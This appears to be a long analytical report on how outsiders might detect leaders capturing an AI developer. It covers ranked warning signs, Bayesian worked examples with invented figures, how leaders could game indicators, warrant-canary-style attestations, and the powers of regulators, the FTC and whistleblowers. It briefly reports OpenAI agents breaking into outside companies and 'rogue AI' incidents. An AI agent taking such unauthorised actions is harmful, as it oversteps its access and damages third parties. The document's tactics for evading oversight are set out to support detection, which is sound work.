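| Place | Sign | Evidence for its place | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The board gets less information, or gets it late or wrong | Oversight falls first in states, and OpenAI's directors describe omissions a year ahead | Medium |
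| 2 | Oversight staff and executives lose resources or direct contact with directors | Legislatures lose the ability to investigate early, and Murati stopped short of going to the board | Low to medium |
| 3 | Leaders try to remove a critical director, or fill seats with allies | The attempt to remove Toner came about a month before the dismissal | Low |
| 4 | Outside testers lose access or the right to publish | The media and civil society come second in states, but testers are easier to exclude | Low |
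| 5 | The company changes its charter or voting rules to weaken a check | Elections fall last in states, and such changes need formal consent | Low |
| 6 | Leaders openly defy a check | A leader rarely needs to defy a check that no longer works | High that it comes late, if it comes at all |

Only the first and last steps in this order have much support for their positions. The four in between could easily occur in a different order, especially at a company preparing for a stock-market listing, which may rewrite its voting rules for reasons unrelated to any earlier step. Leaders can also skip steps. A founder who already controls who sits on the board has little need to withhold information from the directors.

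Safety leaders may resign early or late in the sequence. OpenAI's largest wave of such resignations came in 2024, after the board had lost, so an observer who waited for it would have been about six months late. At another company, a safety leader might see a problem first and leave before the directors hear of it.

The signs that depend on AI are also missing from the table, because neither source of evidence covers them. No declining democracy in the study had a leader with private use of an unrestricted model, and nobody has accused OpenAI's leaders of exempting themselves from logging in 2023. Such signs may come early, since a leader could acquire the permissions without a vote. They could also change the order of the other signs. Altman's return in 2023 depended on employees the company could not replace. If AI could do their work, their threat to resign would carry little weight, whichever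 side they took.

The order of the signs is most useful for deciding what to investigate next. Suppose a tester announces that a developer has ended the tester's access. If the order is roughly right, the board may already have been getting less information for months, so the observer should ask the directors when they last received full test results and who sent them.

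## False alarms, missed captures and staged signs

Knowing which signs usually come first does not settle how worried an observer should be when one of them appears. That also depends on how often the sign appears at companies where nothing is wrong, and on how likely capture seemed beforehand. Bayes' rule combines these figures. Its simplest form uses odds:

*odds of capture after the sign = odds of capture before the sign × likelihood ratio*

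Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent means odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, which here is 0.25 ÷ 1.25, or 20 percent.

### What one sign is worth

Suppose a developer has a 2 percent chance of capture in any given year. This figure is invented because nobody knows the real one. The starting odds are then 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or about 0.0204.

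Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a developer has been captured, and then one of its independent directors leaves. At the listed companies that Fahlenbrach and colleagues studied, at least one independent director left in 36.8 percent of company-years, which we can use as the rate without capture. We have to invent the rate under capture, say 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is then 60 ÷ 36.8, or 1.63, which raises the odds of capture from 0.020 to 0.033 and the chance from 2 percent to 3.2 percent.

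A surprise departure is stronger evidence because it is rarer, occurring in about 13 percent of company-years in the same study. If it occurs in 40 percent of years under capture (another invented figure), the ratio is 3.1 and the chance of capture rises to 5.9 percent.

Out of 1,000 company-years, 20 involve capture. Surprise departures occur in 8 of those 20 and in about 127 of the other 980. An observer who raised the alarm after every surprise departure would therefore raise it about 135 times and be wrong about 127 times.

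A better estimate of how often captured companies lose a director unexpectedly would not help much. Even if all of them did, the chance of capture after such a departure would be only 14 percent, because so many sound companies lose directors that way too. The best way to improve an indicator is usually to find a version that sound companies rarely show.

### Two signs with one cause

Suppose the developer also cuts its oversight team's budget that year. If we assume that such cuts happen in half of the years when a developer is captured and a tenth of other years, they are five times as likely under capture. Multiplying the odds by 5 as well gives a 24 percent chance of capture.

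But that multiplication is valid only if a budget cut at a sound company is no more likely after a surprise departure. Often it is more likely, because both can have the same cause. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that independent directors were about 26 percent more likely to leave in the year after a chief executive's exit, and also more likely to leave after poor profits or share returns. A new chief executive or a bad year could easily lead to budget cuts too. The study's strictest measure of surprise accounts for both causes, but not for others, such as preparations for a stock-market listing.

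To take account of shared causes, the observer needs the second sign's ratio among companies that have already shown the first:

*combined ratio = ratio of the first sign × ratio of the second sign, given the first*

Suppose a third of sound companies with a surprise departure also cut the oversight budget, instead of a tenth, while the figure for captured companies stays at half. The second ratio then drops from 5 to 1.5, and the chance of capture drops from 24 percent to 8.6 percent. In the imaginary 1,000 company-years, the number of sound companies that show both signs rises from about 13 to about 42, while the number of captured companies that show both stays at 4.

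A sign can also be more informative when the shared causes that might explain it are absent. For example, a cut to the oversight budget is harder to explain innocently in a year of record revenue than in a bad year.

Double counting is an extreme case of the same mistake. Two of the study's measures of surprise have a correlation of 91 percent, because they mostly pick out the same departures. An observer who treated them as separate signs would multiply by 3.1 twice for one director's departure and get a 16 percent chance of capture.

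At an AI developer, one event can produce several entries in an observer's records. When a safety leader resigns, the post may stay empty, the company may merge the team into another, and an outside tester may lose its contact, all within a few weeks. If the resignation caused the rest, the observer should treat them as one group and ask how often the whole group follows a resignation at a sound company. Ten news articles about one resignation can also feel like ten pieces of evidence.

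### Too few developers to check the figures

For a long time, observers of AI developers will have too few cases to correct their biases as weather forecasters do, by comparing thousands of forecasts with what happened. If five companies each have a 2 percent yearly chance of capture, there will be one case every ten years on average, and a 36 percent chance of no case in a decade.

A lack of known cases does not show that capture is rare either. If an observer follows five developers for three years and finds no capture, the result is still statistically compatible with a yearly chance of capture as high as 18 percent per developer. The table shows how much the starting figure matters.

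| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Starting from 0.5% | Starting from 2% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any independent director leaves | 1.6 | 0.8% | 3.2% | 15% |
| A director leaves by surprise | 3.1 | 1.5% | 5.9% | 25% |
| Surprise departure and budget cut, with shared causes | 4.6 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 34% |
| Surprise departure and budget cut, independent | 15 | 7.2% | 24% | 63% |

Two reasonable people could agree about every sign and still disagree about whether a company is in danger, because they started with different estimates of how likely capture is. They should write down those estimates before looking at a particular company. Otherwise they can easily choose one that supports a conclusion they have already reached.

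False alarms will be common. If each of five sound companies has a 13 percent chance of a surprise departure in any given year, at least one company will have one in about half of all years.

Larger samples do not guarantee a good predictor. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit, 2026) compares 50 episodes in which elected leaders began to weaken democracy with similar countries where this did not happen. Across 21 comparisons, each isolating one factor, it found no single formal institution that reliably affected whether decline began. Lower ideological polarisation did reduce the odds. If strong courts alone do not protect a country, observers should not expect to judge whether a company is safe from the state of one committee.

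Van Lit also notes that a democracy may look resilient only because nobody has tried to undermine it. When erosion is gradual and covert, researchers may be unable to tell a resilient democracy from an untested one, even afterwards. Base rates for companies have the same problem, because some companies counted as sound may have been captured without anyone noticing. That would make the signs look more common at sound companies than they are.

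### Why open companies look worse

Outsiders see a sign only if it occurs and somebody discloses it. Two equally sound developers might each have ten failures of internal monitoring in a year, of which one publishes nine and the other publishes two. Anyone who counted published failures would conclude that the first developer was more than four times as bad.

OpenAI revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The disclosure became evidence against OpenAI, although the company would have struggled to hide an incident with outside victims for long. Anthropic probably had more choice about disclosing that its bioweapon filters had been off for eleven months. A rival that had the same fault but published no risk report would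 have looked safer.

The bias is worse if captured companies disclose less than sound ones, which they have good reason to do. Suppose an internal failure occurs in 40 percent of captured years and 13 percent of ordinary years, a ratio of 3.1, and sound companies always publish it. If captured companies publish half of their failures, outsiders see one in 20 percent of captured years, and the ratio falls to 1.5. If they publish only a quarter, the ratio falls to 0.8, and a published failure becomes slight evidence that the company is sound.

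A change in disclosure rules can also create a false trend. Before August 2004, US companies had to report a director's departure promptly only if it followed a disagreement and the director asked for disclosure. From then on, they had to report every departure. Someone counting these reports would have seen a sudden rise even if directors left no more often than before. Newspapers are a poor substitute for these reports. Fahlenbrach and colleagues note that newspapers seldom cover such departures and favour the best-known directors.

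Comparing a company with its own past removes some of the bias, as long as its disclosure practices have stayed the same. An observer can also record whether each sign came to light through the company's own choice, a legal duty, a leak or an outsider's discovery. Signs that every company must disclose are the fairest basis for comparing developers. Failures that a company reported voluntarily should count less against it than failures it tried to hide.

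### Captures made of ordinary steps

Some captures may produce no alarming sign, because every step is lawful and common. *Stealth Authoritarianism* (Varol, 2015) describes how leaders entrench themselves with laws that healthy democracies also have. These leaders sue journalists for libel instead of jailing them, prosecute opponents for ordinary crimes, and pass election rules that supposedly prevent fraud. They turned to these methods partly because, after the Cold War, foreign governments and campaign groups had begun to punish open repression.

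Varol argues that democracy-promotion programmes made matters worse by looking for open abuses, which let leaders who avoided those claim a clean record. A published list of capture indicators could have the same effect. A developer that avoided the listed indicators could cite this as proof of good governance, and observers who relied on the list would have trouble disagreeing.

Harmless rules can also do damage in combination. In *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order*, the Princeton professor Scheppele gives an example from Hungary. German election law lets electoral districts vary in size by up to 25 percent, although European guidelines recommend no more than 10. This does little harm in Germany, because party lists fill half the seats and the method of allocating them restores proportionality. Soon after taking office in 2010, Viktor Orbán's government halved the number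 of seats in Hungary's parliament, so it had to redraw every district. The new districts varied in size by up to 25 percent.

Hungary also adopted an Italian rule that compensates the winning party in the allocation of list seats. Together these rules produced one of the most disproportionate election systems in Europe. Yet critics of the districts had to explain what was wrong with a rule that Germany used.

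A developer's leaders could combine ordinary company rules in the same way. Many technology companies give their founders extra votes, many safety teams report to a head of research, and most outside testers sign confidentiality agreements. A company with all three might have nobody who both knows about a dangerous decision and can stop it. An evaluator who scored each arrangement separately would record three weak signs and miss the problem.

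*The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013), also by Scheppele, is subtitled "Why governance checklists do not work". An observer can supplement a checklist by tracing one imaginary decision through the company after every rule change. Suppose the chief executive orders a private, unlogged copy of the best model. Who would notice, whom could they tell, and could that person reverse the order without the chief executive's help? A rule change that leaves any of these questions without an answer matters even if every rival has the same rule.

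The statistics would also miss some lawful steps. When Hungary lowered its judges' retirement age, the forced retirements opened up nearly half of the lower-court presidencies, according to Scheppele's *Autocratic Legalism* (2018). A developer could likewise use an age limit to remove its older directors. In 2004, 77 percent of S&P 500 companies had a mandatory retirement policy for outside directors, usually at 70 or 72, so a new one would look routine. The statistical model behind the running example's 13 percent already treats directors aged 70 or over as much more likely to leave, so it would probably class many of these exits as expected.

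Other changes are ambiguous. Orbán and Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan both added judges to their constitutional courts while giving the courts many more cases to hear. According to *Autocratic Legalism*, critics could not tell whether the leaders were packing the courts or giving them the help they needed. If a developer doubled both the size and the workload of its safety committee, an observer should look at who chose the new members.

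Not every lawful change is suspicious. Most companies that adopt an age limit for directors just want a younger board, and some democracies that survived went through similar sequences of small changes.

### Loyal successors

Resignations are a useful sign of capture only while there are still people who might resign in protest. Orbán replaced opposition figures and neutral experts in public institutions, and gave their successors longer terms. A company's leaders could likewise replace a critical director with a friend who serves for ten years without objecting.

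This can reverse the meaning of a year without departures. In the running example, a year in which no independent director leaves lowers the chance of capture from 2 percent to 1.3 percent, because captured companies are assumed to lose directors more often. But suppose their 60 percent departure rate applies only while leaders are replacing their critics, and drops to 20 percent once their allies hold the seats. For an observer who starts watching after the replacements, a year without departures should raise the chance of capture slightly, to 2.5 percent.

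An observer needs to know who left before monitoring began and who chose their successors. It also helps to look for signs of disagreement other than resignations, such as split votes or launches that a committee delayed.

Visible dissent doesn't rule out capture either. The leaders described in *Autocratic Legalism* often leave a few small newspapers and "perhaps even a visible dissident or three", because these make the country look free. The public has learned to associate dictatorship with tanks and mass arrests, so leaders avoid both. Similarly, a captured developer might employ a few outspoken safety researchers who have no influence over releases.

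This makes it slightly less reassuring that Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly voiced their worries about AI while working at Anthropic. Their freedom to speak is still better than silence, and there is no evidence that anyone tolerates them for show. Stronger evidence against capture would be a decision that changed because someone like them objected.

### Signs that leaders learn to satisfy

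Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people treat it as a target. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) uses a model of AI training to show that penalties on detected faults can favour hidden ones. Company leaders likewise have an incentive to hide faults if critics punish only what they can see. The table lists some ways to satisfy an indicator without preserving the safeguard it is meant to track.

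| Indicator | How leaders could avoid triggering it | A harder test to pass |
|---|---|---|
| A safety post stays empty for three months | Name an acting head in the eleventh week | The new head has delayed a release |
| Oversight teams' share of research computing falls | Relabel product work as safety work | An auditor checks a sample of computing jobs |
| Outside testers lose access | Announce a short pilot with a well-known tester | The tester publishes criticism and keeps its access |
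| Directors receive less information | Send a thousand pages the night before the vote | Directors have time to consult an outside expert |

Leaders can also pair a harmful change with an attractive one. Ecuador's 2008 constitution gave the president much more power and expanded the list of citizens' rights. A developer could abolish its safety committee's veto on the day it announced a large grant for safety research, and most coverage might be about the grant. An observer can guard against this by recording the two changes separately and assessing how each affects the checks on the leaders' power.

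Some of these reforms may later have real effects, even if they were made for show. Varol thinks stealth authoritarianism can sometimes create conditions in which democracy later grows. A committee created for show may likewise gain members who take their powers seriously.

A developer can hide a change more easily than it can stage a reform. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares successive versions of developers' safety policies with the companies' accounts of what they changed. In the second version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the original promise to pause became a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". The study found no account from Anthropic of this change.

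So the promise to pause had weakened well before February 2026, when the third version openly dropped it. That version also removed a commitment to delete a model's weights. Anthropic had announced that it was removing hard unilateral commitments in general, but it didn't mention this one. Anyone who relied on the company's announcements would have missed both the earlier weakening and the removal of the deletion commitment. But Anthropic had published every version, so anyone could find the changes by comparing the texts, and the company probably wasn't trying to hide them.

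Observers can make their indicators harder to game by keeping some of them private. They can leave a sealed, dated copy of these with someone both sides trust, to show that they did not invent them later. They can also choose at random which safeguard to examine each quarter, so that leaders have to keep all of them in good order.

### Making silence informative

Most of the problems so far arise because outsiders cannot interpret silence. If a developer says nothing about who can access its model weights, its access controls may be working or may no longer exist. Regular attestations can fix this, because outsiders who know when one is due will notice if it is missing.

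Internet companies have tried a version of this called a warrant canary. The US government can demand customer data with a national security letter and forbid the company to reveal that it has received one. A company can therefore regularly publish a statement that it has received no such letter, and stop publishing it if one arrives. *What is a warrant canary?*, a 2014 guide from the digital-rights group EFF, explains that readers may then infer that the company has received a letter.

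The method depends on a person's reluctance to sign something false. The Intercept's *First Look Media Publishes Warrant Canary, Releases AutoCanary* (2015) explains that the company lets the old statement expire. It does not have to accuse anyone or reveal a secret.

Suppose an AI developer's head of security regularly signs a statement that nobody can access the model weights alone, and the chief executive then gains the power to do so. The head of security may be too frightened to tell a journalist, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it. But they can refuse to sign the next statement, which takes less courage than publicly accusing the chief executive.

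Suppose such a statement lapses in 2 percent of years at sound companies and 50 percent of years at captured ones (both figures are invented). The likelihood ratio is 25, so a lapse raises the chance of capture from 2 percent to 34 percent. A statement that arrives on time lowers the chance to about 1 percent.

A lapse alone is a stronger sign than the surprise departure and the budget cut together, even when those two are independent, mostly because lapses are rare at sound companies. About two lapses in three would still be false alarms. Whether a 34 percent chance of capture justifies an action depends on the action's downsides.

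A failed attempt to use silence as a signal at OpenAI shows why the schedule matters. In 2024 the company began releasing former employees from agreements not to criticise it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former employees who had not said whether they were free to speak. The list was meant to make their silence more conspicuous as more people confirmed their release.

Most of the people OpenAI released from non-disparagement agreements said nothing in public, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, who commented on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* after speaking to many of them. Another commenter said he had kept quiet at first because his agreement also barred him from mentioning its existence. None of these people had promised to speak by a certain date, so their silence had many possible explanations.

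### What could go wrong with attestations

A leader could pressure someone into signing a false statement. People usually defend warrant canaries by arguing that the US constitution makes it hard for the government to force anyone to lie. When EFF wrote its guide, no court had upheld compelled false speech, but none had ruled on a canary either. *Warrant Canaries and Disclosure by Design* concludes that a company could sometimes use the constitution to resist an order to keep publishing a false canary.

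That defence does not help an employee, because the constitution's guarantee of free speech restrains the government and not private employers. One commenter on the OpenAI post thought a private contract could require false statements, although a court might refuse to enforce it. A loyal head of security might sign a false statement without any pressure. If only 10 percent of captured companies let the statement lapse, because the rest have someone willing to sign, the ratio falls from 25 to 5 and a lapse raises the chance of capture to only 9 percent.

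Another comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* suggests a remedy in which a company would mark certain promises as "underlined statements", and employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions for the public to see beside them. A false attestation would then require the silence of everyone who knew the truth, as well as a willing signer. Someone outside the company would have to control the employees' comments, since its leaders could otherwise delete them. Some comments would come from employees who were mistaken or held a grudge, so a single one would be weak evidence.

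Lawyers may prevent an attestation from appearing. In *Reddit's Warrant Canary Just Died*, the security expert Schneier (2016) calls the warrant canary a "high-school trick" that would not fool a judge, though he admits they seemed to be working so far. The Open University's *Resisting Access Requests* warns that canaries are not legal everywhere. In Australia, for example, silently removing one is unlawful for several kinds of government warrant.

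Those objections concern secret government orders and would seldom apply to a statement about a company's own safeguards. A developer's lawyers would worry instead that a plaintiff could use any signed statement in court. They might advise the company to stop publishing the statement before a stock-market listing, or to replace "nobody can open the model weights alone" with "we maintain appropriate controls on model weights". The vaguer wording could remain true after the safeguard was gone. To prevent this, the company could agree on the exact wording with a regulator or an outside tester and require their consent for any change.

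In 2018, the online storage company SpiderOak replaced its warrant canary with a transparency report that listed zero warrants and zero national security letters. Commenters on Schneier (2018), *SpiderOak's Warrant Canary Died*, disagreed about what this meant. One suspected a clever way to lie, while another complained that rumours had spread without verification. A developer that wants to change the format of its attestations should publish the old and new versions side by side for at least one period.

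Carelessness is probably the most common problem. In 2015 EFF and several partners launched Canary Watch to track warrant canaries. It tracked eleven at first and almost seventy a year later. Many companies updated their statements days or weeks late, or never. Some moved them to another web address or changed the wording slightly, and a few statements disappeared and later came back unchanged. These lapses led to "numerous false alarms", and the partners stopped monitoring after a year, although they considered the project a success.

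Some changes were easier to interpret. Pinterest reported "National Security: 0" every quarter from 2013 until 2015, when it switched to a range of 0 to 249. Companies that have received a national security request may report the number only in such ranges, so Pinterest had probably received one. But even a convincing signal may contain little information. After Reddit's canary disappeared in 2016, Schneier pointed out that nobody knew whether the suspected request covered one user or millions. Developers could avoid this problem by publishing a separate statement for each safeguard, so readers would at least know which safeguard to ask about.

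Companies do not always report on time, even when the law requires it. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that about half of the director departures in their data had no prompt report of the kind US rules had required since 2004. Some companies did not file one, and others announced the departure only in their annual notice to shareholders. The assumed 2 percent rate of innocent lapses may therefore be far too low. At 20 percent, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5, and a missing statement would raise the chance of capture only to 5 percent.

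A grace period would filter out many of these lapses. The observer could wait 30 days after a missed deadline, ask both the company and the signatory for an explanation, and record a lapse only if the statement is still missing. If this reduces innocent lapses from 20 percent to 2 percent and lapses under capture from 50 percent to 45 percent, the chance of capture after a recorded lapse is 31 percent. The warning would come a month later, a short delay compared with the year of warning that OpenAI's directors had in 2023 but long enough for a developer to finish training another model.

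## Who can watch from outside

A missing attestation is useful as a warning only if someone outside the company notices it and can demand an explanation. Journalists, researchers, investors, regulators and testers could all do this, but they differ in what they can see, what they can force a company to hand over and what they may publish. Officials who can compel a company to produce evidence usually have to keep it confidential, while the people who can publish most freely have no power to compel it.

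### Journalists, researchers and public records

Journalists have no right to see a company's documents, but they can publish what they confirm. The public first learned about the October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and the plan for Anthropic's founder share from news reports. Reporters tend to hear about events that upset someone enough to talk, so they are well placed to discover a forced exit. They may not hear about a gradual change, such as a board's papers getting shorter, because it may not upset anyone that much.

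Researchers need only archived copies of a company's public policies to find changes that the company never announced, as the study *Silent Revision* did. But they can't tell from those copies whether anyone follows the policies.

Anyone can order a copy of a company's certificate of incorporation and its amendments from the public registry in Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated. Private companies don't have to file their bylaws or their shareholders' voting agreements, so the record may show that a class of shares can elect directors without showing who controls those votes. Someone also has to check the record, and in xAI's case more than a year passed before anyone did.

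### Investors and securities regulators

Investors in a private company get information by contract and seldom share it. Before Anthropic filed to list its shares, PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note for investors, called founder control and the future of the Long-Term Benefit Trust "binary unknowns". It scored the company's governance at 8.0 and projected a score between 5.5 and 8.5 after the filing, the widest range on its scorecard.

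US securities law requires much more of listed companies. Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had listed in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

A listed company must file a notice called Form 8-K within four business days when a director resigns or declines to stand for re-election, or when certain top officers leave. If the director is leaving over a disagreement about the company's operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows this, the notice must describe the disagreement. The company must also attach any letter the director wrote about it and publish any reply the director makes to the notice.

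The rule covers only directors and a short list of senior officers, so a head of safety can leave without any filing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has to report changes in its own board but not changes in Google DeepMind's safety leadership. If the executives know of no disagreement, the company doesn't have to give a reason.

The reasons that directors do give for leaving are unreliable. Fahlenbrach and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Bar-Hava and colleagues, which found that departing directors generally did not state their true reasons. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 26 percent of directors who had resigned or planned to resign said they were worried about personal liability and their reputations. Investors seem to discount the official explanation, since share prices fall on average when a company announces a surprise departure. For an outside observer, the date on the form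 is likewise more reliable than the stated reason.

Other rules for listed companies bear more directly on capture. A company must report an amendment to its charter or bylaws within four business days, unless it disclosed the proposal to shareholders before a vote. Nasdaq also requires that the board approve, and the company disclose, any waiver of the code of conduct for a director or executive officer. These codes usually cover matters such as conflicts of interest, but if Anthropic wrote its limits on access to internal models into its code of conduct, exempting the chief executive from them would require board approval and public disclosure.

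Delaware law lets shareholders with a proper purpose inspect board minutes and the material that directors received. This is the closest an outsider can get to finding out whether a board is being told less than before. But shareholders who suspect wrongdoing must first show some credible basis for it, which is difficult before a scandal, and the company can insist that they keep what they learn confidential.

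Shareholders may also not mind capture if the company is making money. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that investors can price risk but more often reward speed.

### State AI laws and attorneys general

California and New York have laws aimed at the most powerful AI models. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, is in force. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* contains its final text. Their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those companies must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and follow it.

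The table compares these laws with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

| Subject | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the safety framework | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Publish with a justification within 30 days | Send to the regulator within five business days |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Confidential summary every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | No separate regular report |
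| Serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Staff who report dangers | Legal protection for some | No section on this | A promise not to retaliate |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, under the EU's AI Act |

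The most useful state duty for detecting capture is the requirement that companies publish their reasons for changing their frameworks. Each framework has to describe the company's internal governance and how it protects unreleased model weights from insiders as well as outsiders. Suppose a framework says that two people must approve any access to the weights. If the company then gave its chief executive access without those approvals, it would be breaking the law unless it changed the framework and published its reasons. But companies write their own frameworks, so they can keep the promises vague.

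Most of the other duties depend on a definition of catastrophic risk that leaves out capture. The definition covers only risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, points out that a crime the model commits on a person's orders falls outside the definition, whatever its scale. A chief executive who used an unrestricted model to spy on directors would therefore not trigger an incident report.

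The quarterly summaries of risks from internal use might reveal more, but both states exempt them from their open-records laws. The developer must summarise "any assessment" it has made, so if it stopped making assessments it would have nothing to send, though it might then breach its own framework. California's summaries go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which according to LawAI has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes yearly outside audits starting in 2030, but the final law does not include them. Another analysis from the California Legislature calls the bill's approach "very light-touch".

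A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can write its own rules, while California's agency lacks such broad power, according to the law firm DWT's summary, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The original New York bill would have let the state's attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final act only requires developers to keep the unredacted versions for five years, though the office could write a rule requiring them to send it their frameworks.

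The RAISE Act also requires large developers to name their owners. A private developer must name everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the previous five years, while a developer with listed shares must name only owners of 50 percent or more. Anthropic's founder share carries just over half of the votes on general matters, but the act does not define an ownership "interest", so the new office may have to decide whether votes count as one.

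State attorneys general can investigate and sue. California's attorney general also receives whistleblower reports and is the only official who can seek fines under SB 53. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have extra access to OpenAI through the undertakings they obtained in 2025. That access depended on OpenAI's nonprofit parent, so they have no similar access to Anthropic or xAI.

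### The EU code and the AI Office

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code addresses the internal balance of power more directly than the state laws do. Companies that sign must assign responsibility for these risks at every level, including the board, and give those responsible adequate staff, money, computing power and information. They describe these arrangements in a framework that they send unredacted to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. If a developer moved its safety reviewers under the head of product, the AI Office might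 learn of it before the public did.

The AI Office can demand documents and test models, and the Commission can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

But the code sets no minimum for "adequate" resources, so a developer could cut its oversight team's share of computing power and still claim to comply. The AI Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market, while several of the most worrying signs involve models that stay inside the company. The AI Office also has to protect companies' confidential information, so Europeans may learn little of what their regulator knows.

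### Compelled access at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, provided the clearest recent example of a government using its legal powers to demand developers' records. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) first reported the demand. In mid-October, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026).

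The FTC's demands were each 50 pages long. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported on 26 October that the FTC wanted documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. That day the agency also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It said that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands, but did not name them. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" with the FTC. Anthropic warned investors that the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to its models.

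No journalist or outside tester could obtain evidence like this. Internal messages about the Hugging Face incident, for example, might show whether executives told OpenAI's safety committee about the earlier failures. But the FTC looks for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, and has no duty to protect a board from its chief executive. It could act if a developer misled its customers about a safeguard, such as by advertising that its safety committee could stop any release when the committee had already lost that power. A published attestation would give the FTC a specific statement to test.

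The evidence may also take a long time to reach anyone outside the FTC. The agency generally keeps what it collects confidential during an investigation, and the public may see some of it only if the agency sues or settles. By then the developer could have replaced the models, and possibly the directors, described in the documents.

Private lawsuits can produce evidence faster. Elon Musk lost his case against OpenAI, but it put the main figures in the 2023 dispute under oath and revealed the safety committee's requests for delays. But the public has to wait for someone with the money and legal grounds to sue, and then sees only the evidence relevant to that case.

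### Staff who report wrongdoing

Staff can see signs that outsiders can't, so it matters whom they can safely tell. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". A California State Assembly analysis quotes the letter's complaint that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The signatories did not expect special corporate structures to fix this problem.

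SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague who can investigate. LawAI finds it unclear who counts as covered. The term could be read broadly enough to include anyone in information security, who might notice an executive collecting permissions, or so narrowly that it includes only part of the safety team. An assistant who prepares the board's papers is probably excluded under either reading.

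California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a breach of the law. But a leader can take most steps towards capture lawfully, so the law may not protect an employee who reports one. SB 53 does not protect contractors or outside testers, and it does not cover reports made to testers or journalists. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, an outside tester, and SB 53 would probably not have protected those conversations.

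An employee who qualifies has a fairly strong position in court. They need to show only that their report probably contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, which is 0.002 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which SB 53 counts a developer as large, so a company would have more reason to fear the damages from a lawsuit.

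The law also gives boards a source of information besides the chief executive. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for covered employees, send monthly updates to anyone who files a report, and share the reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The company does not have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it, but the law does not forbid doing so. An observer should therefore ask who runs the channel and whether the chief executive can read everything in it.

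Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomed the law's secure internal reporting channel and its requirement to post employees' rights at work. But an internal channel is of limited use once the company's leaders control everyone who can act on the reports. Employees would then need to go to an outside authority.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors and protects reports of a substantial danger to the public even when nobody has broken the law. Under federal rules, companies may not stop anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can pay informants a share of any large penalty. An employee could report to the Commission if, for example, they knew that a company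 had misled investors about its board's powers.

### Public scorecards and trackers

The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which first appeared in December 2024 and had two more editions in 2025. For the July 2025 edition, a panel of experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators in six areas, including current harms and information sharing. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

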